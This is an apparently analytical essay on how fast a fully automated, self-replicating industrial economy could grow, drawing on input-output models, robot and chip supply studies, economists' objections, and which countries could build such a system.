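| 1 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 2.9 |

Long delays slow growth but don't stop it, and they reduce the benefit of better machines. With a two-year delay, doubling a from 0.8 to 1.6 raises the growth rate only from 0.38 to 0.54.

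In the full model, structures are about half of all capital, and Binder gives them a longer delay than equipment. If equipment takes about five weeks to come into use, the maximum rate (before accounting for costlier mining) is 0.66 with a half-year delay for structures, 0.59 with one year and 0.48 with two. The relevant delay is about half the construction time, because materials arrive throughout construction, the last of them just before the factory opens. Most factories take one to two years to build, so a delay of six months to a year is normal. The rates in the main table assume six months.

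The fast result therefore does not depend on robots building at record speed, though such speed is possible. Tesla's Shanghai car factory took 168 days to build, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish structures in three to six months.

### Ore, oil and electricity

Growth at these rates would soon use up the best deposits. In the steel economy, if worse ore halved what a steelmaking machine can produce, the share of machines making steel would have to rise from half to two-thirds. The growth rate would fall from 0.4 to 0.23, and the doubling time would rise from 1.7 years to 3.

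The fall is so steep because steelmaking makes up half of that economy. Mining metal ores is a tiny part of a real economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that over the first several doublings, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much capital per tonne, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. Together, these increases would lower the yearly growth rate by only about 0.02.

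Copper is the metal most likely to slow the doubling. Mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Each time the grade halves, miners must process twice as much rock for the same amount of copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would mean mining about as much again, some 800 million tonnes. Binder calculates that an economy ten times the present size would work ore with about 0.15% copper and need more than three times the capital per tonne. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are inside the crystals of common rock, and geologists estimate that extraction takes 100 to 1,000 times the energy.

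An economy doubling every 1.2 years would reach ten times its present size in four years, after a little over three doublings. Growth beyond that depends on replacing copper. Aluminium is abundant, and an aluminium cable can carry the same current at half the weight, although it is thicker. Motors wound with aluminium are about 30% larger, which is inconvenient for designers but would hardly limit growth.

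Cheap oil would run out even sooner. According to Binder, building enough capital to double the economy twice would use up most oil reserves. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital as now, the growth rate at emergency utilization would fall from 0.79 to 0.58, and if it needed ten times as much, to 0.41. Coal and natural gas would last much longer, but using them would badly damage the climate.

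The alternative is to run everything on electricity from other sources. At the costs expected for 2030, the rate at emergency utilization, before delays, would then be 0.45 with solar panels and batteries or 0.50 with nuclear power. These lower rates are the most important qualifications to the headline result. In the main table, the only adjustment for this change is a doubling of the capital needs of mining and fuel extraction, which leaves the rate at 0.70. If delays reduced the solar rate in the same proportion as the headline rate, it would be about 0.38, for a doubling time of 1.8 years. Binder likewise says that an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double. Even the 0.38 rate may be too high for solar power, since the batteries store four hours of electricity and factories that run all night need more.

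*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* explains why energy has such a large effect on growth. If a power plant takes T years to generate as much energy as went into building it and everything that supplied it, an economy that runs on such plants cannot grow faster than 1/T per year, even if everything else took nothing to produce. By this measure, solar power today has a payback time of 1.6 years, which caps growth at 0.64 per year. By contrast, machine-tool makers need only about a month to produce enough to replace their own capacity.

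### Better use of known methods

The one-year estimate looks cautious if we expect technology to change. Binder points out that the methods of 2017 suit an economy in which workers are expensive and growth is slow, and he has estimated how much faster the system could double with methods that firms already use or once used. Unstaffed mines and factories could do without offices, canteens and drivers' cabs. Average plants could work more like the best ones. Builders could use lighter, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because what a machine produces in its thirtieth year hardly matters if the economy will be vastly larger by then. Several cheap robots with simple tools could replace one expensive specialised machine.

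If construction always matched the fastest demonstrated pace, he calculates that removing what only people need would allow a growth rate of up to 0.88 per year. All four changes together would allow about 1.3. He also considers reviving older production methods where they use less capital. His central estimate is a rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

The evidence for these changes is uneven. It is hard to dispute that robots need no offices, but the limits for lighter equipment are engineering estimates from an AI model, Claude, unsupported by measurements. Binder also has not recalculated the effects of depletion for the new methods. Electrification makes a large difference. Before delays, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds a rate of 1.15 for an economy without offices and the like that still uses present energy sources, but only 0.48 if it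 runs on present-day solar power. A doubling time of four to eight months therefore requires either continued use of fossil fuels or much cheaper clean power.

### Learning curves

To judge how much growth might speed up as manufacturers learn, Forethought collected estimates of how many times an industry must double its production before its costs halve. The estimates are one to ten doublings for chemicals, one to two and a half for hardware and about three for the economy as a whole. Forethought expects one to five for robots. If robots cost half as much to make, the same industry can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

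If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. Production then grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years, instead of the nine years it would take at a constant doubling time. The pattern has to fail at some point, because continuing it would give infinitely many doublings in six years.

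Past learning may also be a poor guide to this kind of growth. The learning curves record costs in money, and much of the saving came from using fewer workers, which matters little once labour is nearly free. Binder calculates that with free labour, American production methods of 1947 would have supported more than twice the growth rate of those of 2017. Over those seventy years manufacturers learned to produce more per worker, largely by adding machines, so they now need more capital for each unit of output. Learning in an automated economy might do more for growth, because engineers would be trying to save capital, but no one has measured a curve for that kind of learning.

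Forethought nevertheless extends the learning curves from about 100,000 humanoid robots to 10¹⁴, the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power. The doubling time falls from a year to a few days with the slowest learning in its range, and to less than a second with the fastest. No physical factory could double in a second, so the calculation mostly shows that learning curves alone are not enough to predict where acceleration would stop.

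### How fast it could ever become

Forethought bases its limit of days or weeks on animals. In good conditions, fruit fly populations double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. It excludes bacteria, which can double in hours, because they may be too simple to build complicated machines. A commenter on Forethought's note objected that evolution need not have found the fastest way to reproduce, so engineers might do better. The limit may also be too short, because flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made. In the terms used for factories, their closure is low, and a system that has to start from ore has much more work to do.

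*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* instead estimates the limit from physics, by designing a solar power system that returns the energy used to build it as fast as possible. Today's panels are heavy because they must survive outdoors for 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only about a year. The proposed panel is a plastic film weighing 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, generate the current. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the metal rust, supply power at night.

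With storage and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, this system would return the energy in its materials in 10.4 days. The factories that make it also take energy to build, and the faster the economy grows, the younger they are on average and the less time they have had to repay that energy. Binder puts both into one equation, with g as the growth rate per day:

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

The 154 represents the factories. Solving for g gives 0.054, a doubling time of 13 days, or 16 days after allowing for the time needed to process materials and build plants. Other designs, with different transmission distances and up to twelve days of transport between consecutive steps, have doubling times from about ten days to a month.

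Nobody has built this system, and several of its parts are unproven. Manufacturers do not yet make perovskite panels of this type at scale. A catalyst in the battery has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year, or nearly 9,000 hours. At about five times present world power use, the panels would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain, although seawater holds plenty of iodine and a different design might avoid caesium. To estimate the energy in the factories, Binder had Claude work out the lightest plant that could do each of 36 processes. Today's aluminium smelters take 2.4 times as long as the design assumes to return their energy, and copper smelters and similar plants take 3.4 times as long.

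Even if the panels worked, they would change only how fast the energy supply could grow. When Binder makes energy free in the input-output model, the maximum growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, a doubling time of five and a half months, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. A doubling time of weeks would require equally drastic redesigns of robots, vehicles and chip plants. He thinks it plausible that these complicated products would be the tighter constraint, but he does not estimate how fast they could double.

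## The first years of growth and what could slow it

An economy could double in about a year only if it were already organized for growth. If full automation became possible tomorrow, even a rich country would make too few machine tools and too little metal, and would have almost no robots fit for general work. It would have to build up those industries before it could expand the rest of its economy, so the first doubling would be the slowest.

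### How much a small start matters

Suppose that investors put a share *s* of national output into a new automated sector every year, and that the sector also reinvests everything it produces. Let Y be the yearly output of the old economy, which stays constant, and K the capital of the new sector. Then

dK/dt = gK + sY

where g is the maximum growth rate. The first term is what the sector adds to itself, and the second is what investors add from outside. If the sector starts from nothing, its capital after *t* years is

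K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

If it takes *k* units of capital to produce one unit of output a year, the new sector matches the old economy when K = kY. Solving for the time gives

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

In the United States, k is about 3, and about 13% of output goes into new equipment, buildings and housing. The table gives T in years for k = 3.

| Share of output invested | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1 |
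|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

At a growth rate of 0.6, cutting the investment 130-fold, from 13% to 0.1%, adds only eight years. Because the formula contains a logarithm, each tenfold cut in investment adds at most 2.3/g years, or 3.8 years here. A few determined investors, or the government of a small part of the world economy, could therefore start self-replicating factories that would match the whole economy around them within about a decade.

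The 13% figure is close to an upper limit because much of that investment replaces worn-out buildings and machines, and the old economy would shrink without it. At 5%, T is about six years.

Total output doubles when the new sector is as large as the old economy, and doubles again when the new sector is three times the old economy's size. With g at 0.6 and 13% invested, the first doubling takes 4.5 years and the second takes 1.8.

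The formula assumes that the new sector can always buy what it needs, but a machine-tool maker cannot deliver ten times as many lathes next month just because someone offers to pay for them. A better estimate has to treat each industry separately.

### The build-out, industry by industry

Binder modelled this transition with the 2017 US input-output tables, simplified to 71 industry groups. He finds that electricity output would double in about four years and again in about two more. The number of robots would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

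In the model, a planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and what to build next. The planner may leave any industry idle but may not let people's consumption fall below its present level. Whatever product the planner wants, whether electricity or shoes, the quickest way to get a great deal of it is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to that product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip saves time by going out of the way to reach a motorway.

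In the model, machinery and metals double within months. Both industries are small compared with what rapid growth requires, so shifting a modest amount of resources to them expands them a lot. Power generation grows the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand. Since everything else uses energy, power output is also a reasonable measure of the size of the economy.

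| Conditions | First doubling of energy output (years) | Second doubling (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Present working hours, no building delays | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Emergency utilization, no building delays | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Emergency utilization, half-year delay, up to 50% of output invested | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Emergency utilization, one-year delay, up to 30% of output invested | 6.7 | More than 3.3 |

Saving a larger share of output speeds up growth only until the share reaches about 70%. Beyond that, the industries that make machines and buildings cannot expand any faster. Scrapping and reusing the existing buildings and equipment that the planner can spare saves a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but people are using most of it, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use to a steelworks.

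These results are probably optimistic in assuming a planner who knows the future and coordinates every industry perfectly. Real firms would order the wrong machines, wait for each other and sometimes go bankrupt. The doubling time is also measured only from the point when machines can do every job at mass-production cost. On the other hand, an economy that had spent several years building robot plants and power stations before full automation would have a head start. Four years is a reasonable central estimate for the first doubling, but six or seven would not be surprising.

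The first years of an industrial explosion might not look like the start of abundance. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories for a while. Forethought similarly describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers and raises their productivity, before autonomous factories replace them.

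### Whether manufacturers could supply the robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but they warn against extending the trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

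Announced capacity is also a poor guide to actual output. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reported that Agility Robotics' Oregon factory could build more than 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière put the factory's output at around 150 to 500.

Earlier surges in demand give some indication of how production might respond if robots suddenly became useful. American production of fighter aircraft was growing by a quarter each year before the Second World War mobilisation, and then nearly tripled each year. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with government money and wartime urgency. In the cases most like robotics, the yearly growth multiple (one year's output divided by the previous year's) rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

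They also counted parts and found that the scarcest are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the kind that suits hips and thighs. A fairly simple humanoid needs six, so current output could supply 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry bought any. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful by comparison. Reducers are easier to make than chips because they need accuracy in micrometres and no clean rooms.

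According to the study, if demand for humanoids surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. They could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million if reducer makers expanded aggressively and new factories opened on time. Reducer supply alone might support 15 million. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Roughly 40,000 people could build the plants and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, a small part of any large country's workforce.

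Binder's figures are of the same order. At emergency utilization, his model has about 20 million robots in use after four years. If production grew at a steady rate from 200,000 a year to the study's plausible range in three years, and kept growing at that rate for a fourth, factories would have made about 13 to 28 million humanoids. With the study's clearly achievable range, they would have made only 4 to 8 million. To match the model, robot makers would therefore have to do well, but not do anything unprecedented. Not all of those robots would have to be humanoids, and Denain and Rivière left out how robots could help build more robots.

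Some estimates are much higher. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd (2025) suggests that manufacturers could reach a billion robots a year within five years by converting existing industry, especially car plants. His comparison is based on how much material car plants handle, but these plants have no stock of reducers, so the count of parts is better evidence about the first few years.

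### What would only delay the start

The common objections to an industrial explosion differ in what they would mean for growth if they were right. Some imply that growth would start a few years later, but that later doublings would be just as fast. Others imply that every doubling would take longer. The most serious imply that the new sector could never run without people, in which case the start-up formula would not apply.

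Slow adoption could also delay growth. According to *Beyond chatbots*, an article from the Swiss business school IMD, even a reasonably priced robot might cost $20,000, about as much as a car. Cars took decades to become common, and the article predicts that robots will spread in a similar way.

Binder replies that AI workers would resemble newly arrived skilled employees more than a new kind of vehicle, since a firm could give them existing jobs. He also notes that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a podcast discussion, one speaker says that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks have not appeared so far. This evidence is all about software, which people could use on devices they already owned, so we can learn little from it about how fast excavators would spread.

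Cars changed the economy only after millions of households had bought one. An automated sector can grow by supplying itself, so it doesn't need millions of households, or even most firms, to adopt it. According to the start-up formula, a sector that attracts only a thousandth of national output and grows at a rate of 0.6 per year still matches the rest of the economy in 12.5 years.

Binder adds that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter, because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for forecasting a date, but a few extra years could matter a great deal to a government that has to write laws or negotiate a treaty.

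Permits can delay growth once or slow it repeatedly. A country that takes three years to legalise driverless excavators loses those three years only once. Requiring a permit for each new plant slows growth repeatedly, but less than an equal delay in construction would, because owners can apply before they have committed any steel or machinery. A fixed quota would slow growth much more. If an authority approved only 50 large plants a year, growth would become linear however fast robots could build. Denain and Rivière found that new factories take as little as six to nine months to build in China but two years or more in most Western countries, and slow permits partly explain the difference.

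 The study does not separate permits from other causes of delay, so the size of their effect is uncertain.

### What would lower the growth rate

Chip production is the most plausible long-term limit on growth. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States, considers AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. It estimates that capacity to make the most advanced chips would then grow at about 17 or 18% a year over the next two or three years, up from the 14% in industry projections. Even with capable humanoid robots, capacity would take more than four years to double, compared with a little over five now.

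Chip production would probably be hard to speed up, mostly because it involves so much waiting. A leading chip factory costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Each silicon wafer then passes through thousands of steps, which can take months. A small change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only at full production volume. Engineers therefore have to run real wafers, find the faults, adjust the process and run it again. Getting a new process to work well has historically taken one or two years. AI could analyse each batch much faster, but it would still have to wait for the next one. Humanoid robots would add little because machines already do nearly all the work except maintenance and repair.

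The factories also need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Dylan Patel of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that ASML would be the main constraint on the growth of AI computing by 2030. If every robot needed a fixed amount of advanced computing, and the supply of that computing grew by 18% a year, the whole industrial system would eventually grow no faster than that, however quickly it could make steel.

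ASML is already expanding faster than this, without AGI. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in April 2026 that the company expected to ship 60 of its standard EUV machines that year, 25% more than in 2025, and to have capacity for 80 in 2027. By July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65, planned to add 30% for 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028. Both increases together would raise capacity to about 110 machines in 2028. The Samsung engineer wrote that an increase to more than 200 within two years would be a reason to reconsider, and ASML's plans are well below that. But output that grows by 30% a year doubles in 2.6 years, and the new machines add to those already in use.

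Better software could also let the same chips do more work. If each year it halved the computing needed per job, 18% more chips could run 2.4 times as many artificial workers. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats improvements in software and chip technology as separate feedback loops, either of which could raise computing power before the whole production chain expanded. The Samsung engineer also leaves open whether better algorithms could make the limits on manufacturing largely irrelevant.

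The number of AI chips the robots would need depends heavily on how much computing it takes to match a human brain. On Binder's central assumptions, 20 million robots would do the work of 80 million people and need about 5 million chips. If matching a brain took 100 times as much computing, they would need 500 million. The controllers in motors and power supplies are less of a worry, because older production methods are good enough for most of them.

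Input-output tables cannot show whether chip production would limit growth, because they assume that extra spending buys extra capacity. The Samsung estimate covers only two or three years, less time than the first doubling of energy output takes in most versions of the model, and its author calls it a guess. Chips probably would not prevent that first doubling, but it is much less certain that chip production could then double every year.

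Weak demand might also slow growth. Firms build factories because they expect to sell the products. If machines took most jobs, many people would lose the wages they spend on those products, and even rich people have little use for more than a few refrigerators. Investors who foresaw this would stop building long before output had doubled ten times.

In the first years, though, most of the new output would go to other builders, since a new power station needs steel and a new steelworks needs machine tools. Consumers could also use far more than they have now. Binder estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's standard of living would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. But people without wages could buy these goods only if they owned some of the machines or received money from those who did.

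Governments and firms might also keep building for reasons unrelated to consumers. Binder expects them to reinvest most of their output to keep up with competitors, and an arms race has no natural limit on spending. Weak demand could reduce the share of output that owners reinvest and might end the growth after several doublings, but it gives little reason to expect that growth would never start.

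### What would prevent full automation

The best-known economic forecasts predict far less growth than an industrial explosion would bring. As Jones and Tonetti report, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, the two estimates amount to about 1% and 7% more output.

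In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, the sceptic points out that earlier transformative technologies did not bring explosive growth. Each wave of machines so far has left essential tasks that only people could do. This history supports caution because it suggests that full automation is hard to achieve, but it is not evidence that full automation would fail to speed up growth.

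Jones and Tonetti have worked out why the remaining tasks matter so much. In their model, tasks are complements, which means that a large quantity of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Suppose that machines do half the tasks and people the other half, and that output Y depends on the two amounts of work, M and H, as follows:

1/Y = 1/M + 1/H

If M and H are both 2, output is 1. If machines become a hundred times as productive, M rises to 200, but output rises only to 1.98. Even unlimited machine work could not raise it above 2. (The formula is a simple case of theirs, chosen for illustration.)

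Jones and Tonetti fitted the full model to American data since 1950 and used it to project future growth. In the projection, growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but so slowly that output is only 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. They tried one path in which machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite in a finite time, and another in which people always keep a few tasks and growth eventually slows. The two paths are very similar for the first 75 years.

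The result depends on how quickly automation spreads from task to task, which the economists estimate from the past. They asked ChatGPT what share of tasks machines had performed at different dates, and they describe this as the weak point of their results so far. In the January 2026 version, machines improve at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people. A later revision by Jones and Tonetti puts the gap at 3 points or more. The forecasts of 4% and 19% are therefore provisional, but the basic point about complements does not depend on them.

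Binder accepts that point but disputes how soon it would matter, replying that workers released from 19 tasks could move to the twentieth. If people still had to do one task in five, the same reasoning would allow only a fivefold increase, or a little over two doublings. The released workers would also have to learn the remaining tasks, which may not take long for routine repair work. According to the Samsung engineer, entry-level training for chip-factory technicians can take eight to ten weeks and a full qualification two years. Worker shortages would come much sooner in jobs that took a decade to learn.

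The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many tasks would still need people when rapid growth began, and for how long. Binder assumes that few or none would, and that AI would soon learn any that remained. Jones and Tonetti assume that the number of these tasks falls gradually, as it has since 1950. AGI would break with that history if it could take over many different tasks at once.

Such tasks are most likely to remain in manual work. Todd wrote that robots barely had the dexterity of a toddler, though they were improving rapidly. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière judged that most humanoids still could not do much useful work. The consultancy McKinsey is optimistic about the market, but its *Humanoid robots* finds a wide gap between pilot projects and commercially viable use. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* lists four problems that makers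 have yet to solve: dexterity, cost, running for long hours without breaking down, and working safely around people without fences.

Reliability may be harder to achieve than a good demonstration suggests. A robot that succeeds at 99% of individual steps will complete a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. To complete 99% of such jobs, it must succeed at about 9,999 steps in 10,000. Until robots are that reliable, people would still need to deal with their failures.

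Better hands would require more parts. Tesla's current Optimus design has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière calculate that if most makers adopted similarly complex hands, each robot's demand for reducers could triple or more. They doubt that early uses such as warehousing need hands this complex, and note that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

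Binder argues that production requires dexterity today because engineers designed every process around human hands. A robot does not have to pick up a drill and squeeze its trigger if the drill is part of its arm. Redesigning processes this way should work well in new factories that make standard products. Repairs are harder to redesign, since a broken machine may be bent, jammed or corroded in ways nobody planned for. Advanced chip factories are among the most automated workplaces, yet they still depend on people for repairs, and the American chip industry expects to be short of technicians in 2030.

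## How many countries could build such a system

Binder writes that an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere", because many countries have enough raw materials and would no longer need the workers. That claim is about where a self-replicating factory system could run, but no country currently makes everything the system would contain. A capable state, meaning one that could build or buy a working seed and keep it growing, would have to get the rest from abroad. The number of capable states therefore depends on what suppliers will sell and what a determined government could copy or steal.

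| Requirement | Main holders in 2026 | How another state could get it |
|---|---|---|
| AI able to run production | Nobody yet; the strongest models are American and Chinese | Rent, download, copy or steal |
| Advanced chips | Factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States | Buy; very hard to copy |
| EUV lithography machines | One Dutch company, ASML | Buy; hardest of all to copy |
| Robots and machine tools | China, Japan, Germany and others | Buy; copy all but the most precise |
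| Precision gears | Japan and China | Buy, or copy within years |
| Rare-earth magnets | China | Buy and stockpile, or design around them |
| Batteries | China, then South Korea and Japan | Buy, or copy within years |
| Energy | Most countries, on a small scale | Build plants with bought equipment |
| Minerals | Many countries for iron, few for some rarer metals | Buy |
| Land | Large, thinly populated countries | Lease abroad |

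### AI that anyone can download

No company has an AI system that can run production without people, so no country can buy or steal one yet. But we can measure how long other countries take to get AI abilities that the leaders already have. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with enough computers can then run the model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap on its index of general ability was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

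The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber tasks, and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture. The furniture test is closer to factory work, and scores on it rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Epoch's average lag for general ability was three months in October 2025, so the lag does not seem to be shrinking. It is still short enough for open models to be useful to a follower. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that made closed models commercially successful.

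A lag of this length would hardly limit the number of capable states. If output doubles every year, a country that starts four months behind an otherwise identical leader has about 80% of the leader's output, and one that starts seven months behind has about 67%. A government could also start building its factories before it had the AI to run them, since construction takes longer than the lag.

But companies publish weights by choice, and they or their governments might stop once a model could run an arms factory. A country that rents a closed model could lose access even more easily. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release. A country without access could train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Sexton (2025) writes in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* that the Chinese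 company DeepSeek used and distilled American models to build R1. Spies could also steal the weights, which are only a large computer file.

Skilled AI researchers are less concentrated than the best models. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations, 32% for American ones, and nearly a third elsewhere. The lag would probably lengthen if the leading AI systems sped up AI research and their owners kept the results secret. Otherwise, AI is likely to spread faster than anything else in the table.

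### Chips, old and new

Only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States mass-produce chips near the most advanced level. They all depend on ASML's EUV machines, and ASML depends on specialised suppliers such as the German optics company Zeiss. Anyone who stole the drawings for an EUV machine would still lack those suppliers and their years of practice.

Buying finished chips is much easier than making them. On Binder's central assumptions, a million robots would need 250,000 chips, which would cost $13 billion including servers and data centres. A rich government could spend that much before other countries agreed on a response. After five doublings, though, the system would need 8 million chips, so the country would need a willing seller or its own chip industry.

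Older chips might be good enough, since they can do the same calculations using more silicon and electricity. Chinese companies cannot buy EUV machines, yet they have made fairly advanced chips with older lithography equipment, at a higher cost. The servers for a million robots would draw about 0.4 gigawatts. If older chips needed ten times as much power, the servers would draw about 4 gigawatts, the output of a few large power stations, which an industrial country could supply. If they needed a hundred times as much, the servers would draw about 40 gigawatts, more than most countries generate.

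In Binder's model, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips slowed growth without stopping it, and older equipment would probably have a similar effect. Better software could make up some of the difference. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards catch up with the best AI within a year. Those cards contain modern chips, however, so the finding shows that less computing power can be enough, but not that old factories could make good enough chips.

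Simpler machines would work reasonably well in some jobs. Robots are such a small part of Binder's fastest-growing economy that a country could build three times as many slow, clumsy ones for roughly another 3% of output. Crude machine tools are a bigger problem because they make inaccurate parts, including parts for the next machine tools. Nobody has shown that a system based on old chips and simple machines could reach closure, but countries that cannot buy the best equipment would have strong reasons to try.

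### Robots and the parts inside them

China uses far more robots than any other country. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a report from the industry's trade body, factories installed about 600,000 industrial robots in 2025:

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 59% |
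| United States | 38,500 | 6% |
| Japan | 36,200 | 6% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 5% |
| Germany | Just under 25,000 | 4% |
| India | 10,500 | 2% |

Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China's metal and machinery industry, which makes parts and tools for other factories, installed 78,700 industrial robots, up 44% in a year. That is more than all industries in the United States and Japan combined.

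The total number of robots at work also varies widely between countries. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) counted 2,027,000 in China in 2024, twice as many as three years earlier and about 44% of the world's total. The federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China has about 4.5 times as many as Japan, which has the second most, and that China's new five-year plan places robotics at the centre of its industrial policy.

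These figures count robots by where they are installed, not by who makes them. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the robots installed in China in 2025, and foreign brands supplied the other 159,000. Foreign brands' sales also grew faster, by 27% compared with 15% for Chinese manufacturers, so China has not yet replaced its foreign suppliers. China's official production figure for early 2026 doesn't change this conclusion, because it exceeds the trade body's count for the whole world in all of 2025 and so must use a wider definition of a robot.

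Robots are also cheap by government standards. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values the robots installed worldwide in a year at $16.7 billion, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, 50,000 robots would cost about $1.5 billion, though the machines and buildings around them would cost much more.

Countries with little robotics of their own can acquire it quickly. India's yearly robot installations grew by an average of 27% a year from 2020 to 2025. At that rate, they would reach the current American level in about five and a half years. In Brazil, the car industry more than tripled its installations in 2025, and the International Federation of Robotics thinks the most likely reason was investment by Chinese carmakers. So foreign companies can bring much of a seed into a country that could not have built it. The host government could later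 seize the plant, although the owner might be able to switch off the AI from abroad.

Some robot parts have far fewer suppliers. Two Japanese companies, Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco, have long led the market for precision robot gears, but Chinese competitors now make them too. A country with a good machine-tool industry could probably learn to make these gears within a few years. The best grinding machines and machine-tool controllers are harder to copy, and their makers are mostly in Japan, Germany and Switzerland.

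China makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, which allow electric motors to be small and strong, and about three-quarters of its lithium-ion batteries. Magnets that must withstand heat also contain dysprosium, a metal that comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. If each robot needed 3 kilograms of magnets, an illustrative figure, a million robots would need 3,000 tonnes, including 60 to 120 tonnes of dysprosium. A government could stockpile that much, but not enough for the number of robots to double many more times. It could instead use ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so motors would be bulkier or weaker.

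### Energy, minerals and land

Most countries could power a small seed. If each robot draws 1 kilowatt, a million robots and their servers use about 1.4 gigawatts. Heavy industry, such as a smelter that makes a million tonnes of aluminium a year, adds another 1.7 gigawatts. The total is 3.1 gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors.

A solar farm produces very roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so supplying 3.1 gigawatts would take about 310 square kilometres. All but the smallest countries could find that much land. After ten doublings the system would need about 317,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Poland. A small country could start a system and double it several times before it needed nuclear power, land abroad or imported electricity.

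A lack of ore is unlikely to exclude many countries at the start, because mining is such a small part of output that a country without deposits could afford to import ore. But some metals come from very few countries. Indonesia produces around 60% of the world's nickel, and most platinum-group metals come from South Africa, Russia and Zimbabwe. Factories can avoid some of these metals, as many battery makers already avoid cobalt and nickel.

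### Eighteen economies compared

The fast doubling times in *The AI Industrial Explosion* come from American statistics, so Binder checked whether the United States was unusual. He calculated the maximum growth rate, assuming free labour, for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies report profits earned elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, whose capital statistics looked faulty. Among the other 16, the rate ranged from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France, or doubling times of 1.8 years to one year. The average was 0.54, the same as the American figure.

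These rates are probably a little low. Binder had to use tables with 45 industries instead of 398, and averaging over such broad groups hides the fastest-growing combinations of industries. With the detailed tables, the American rate rises from 0.54 to 0.61.

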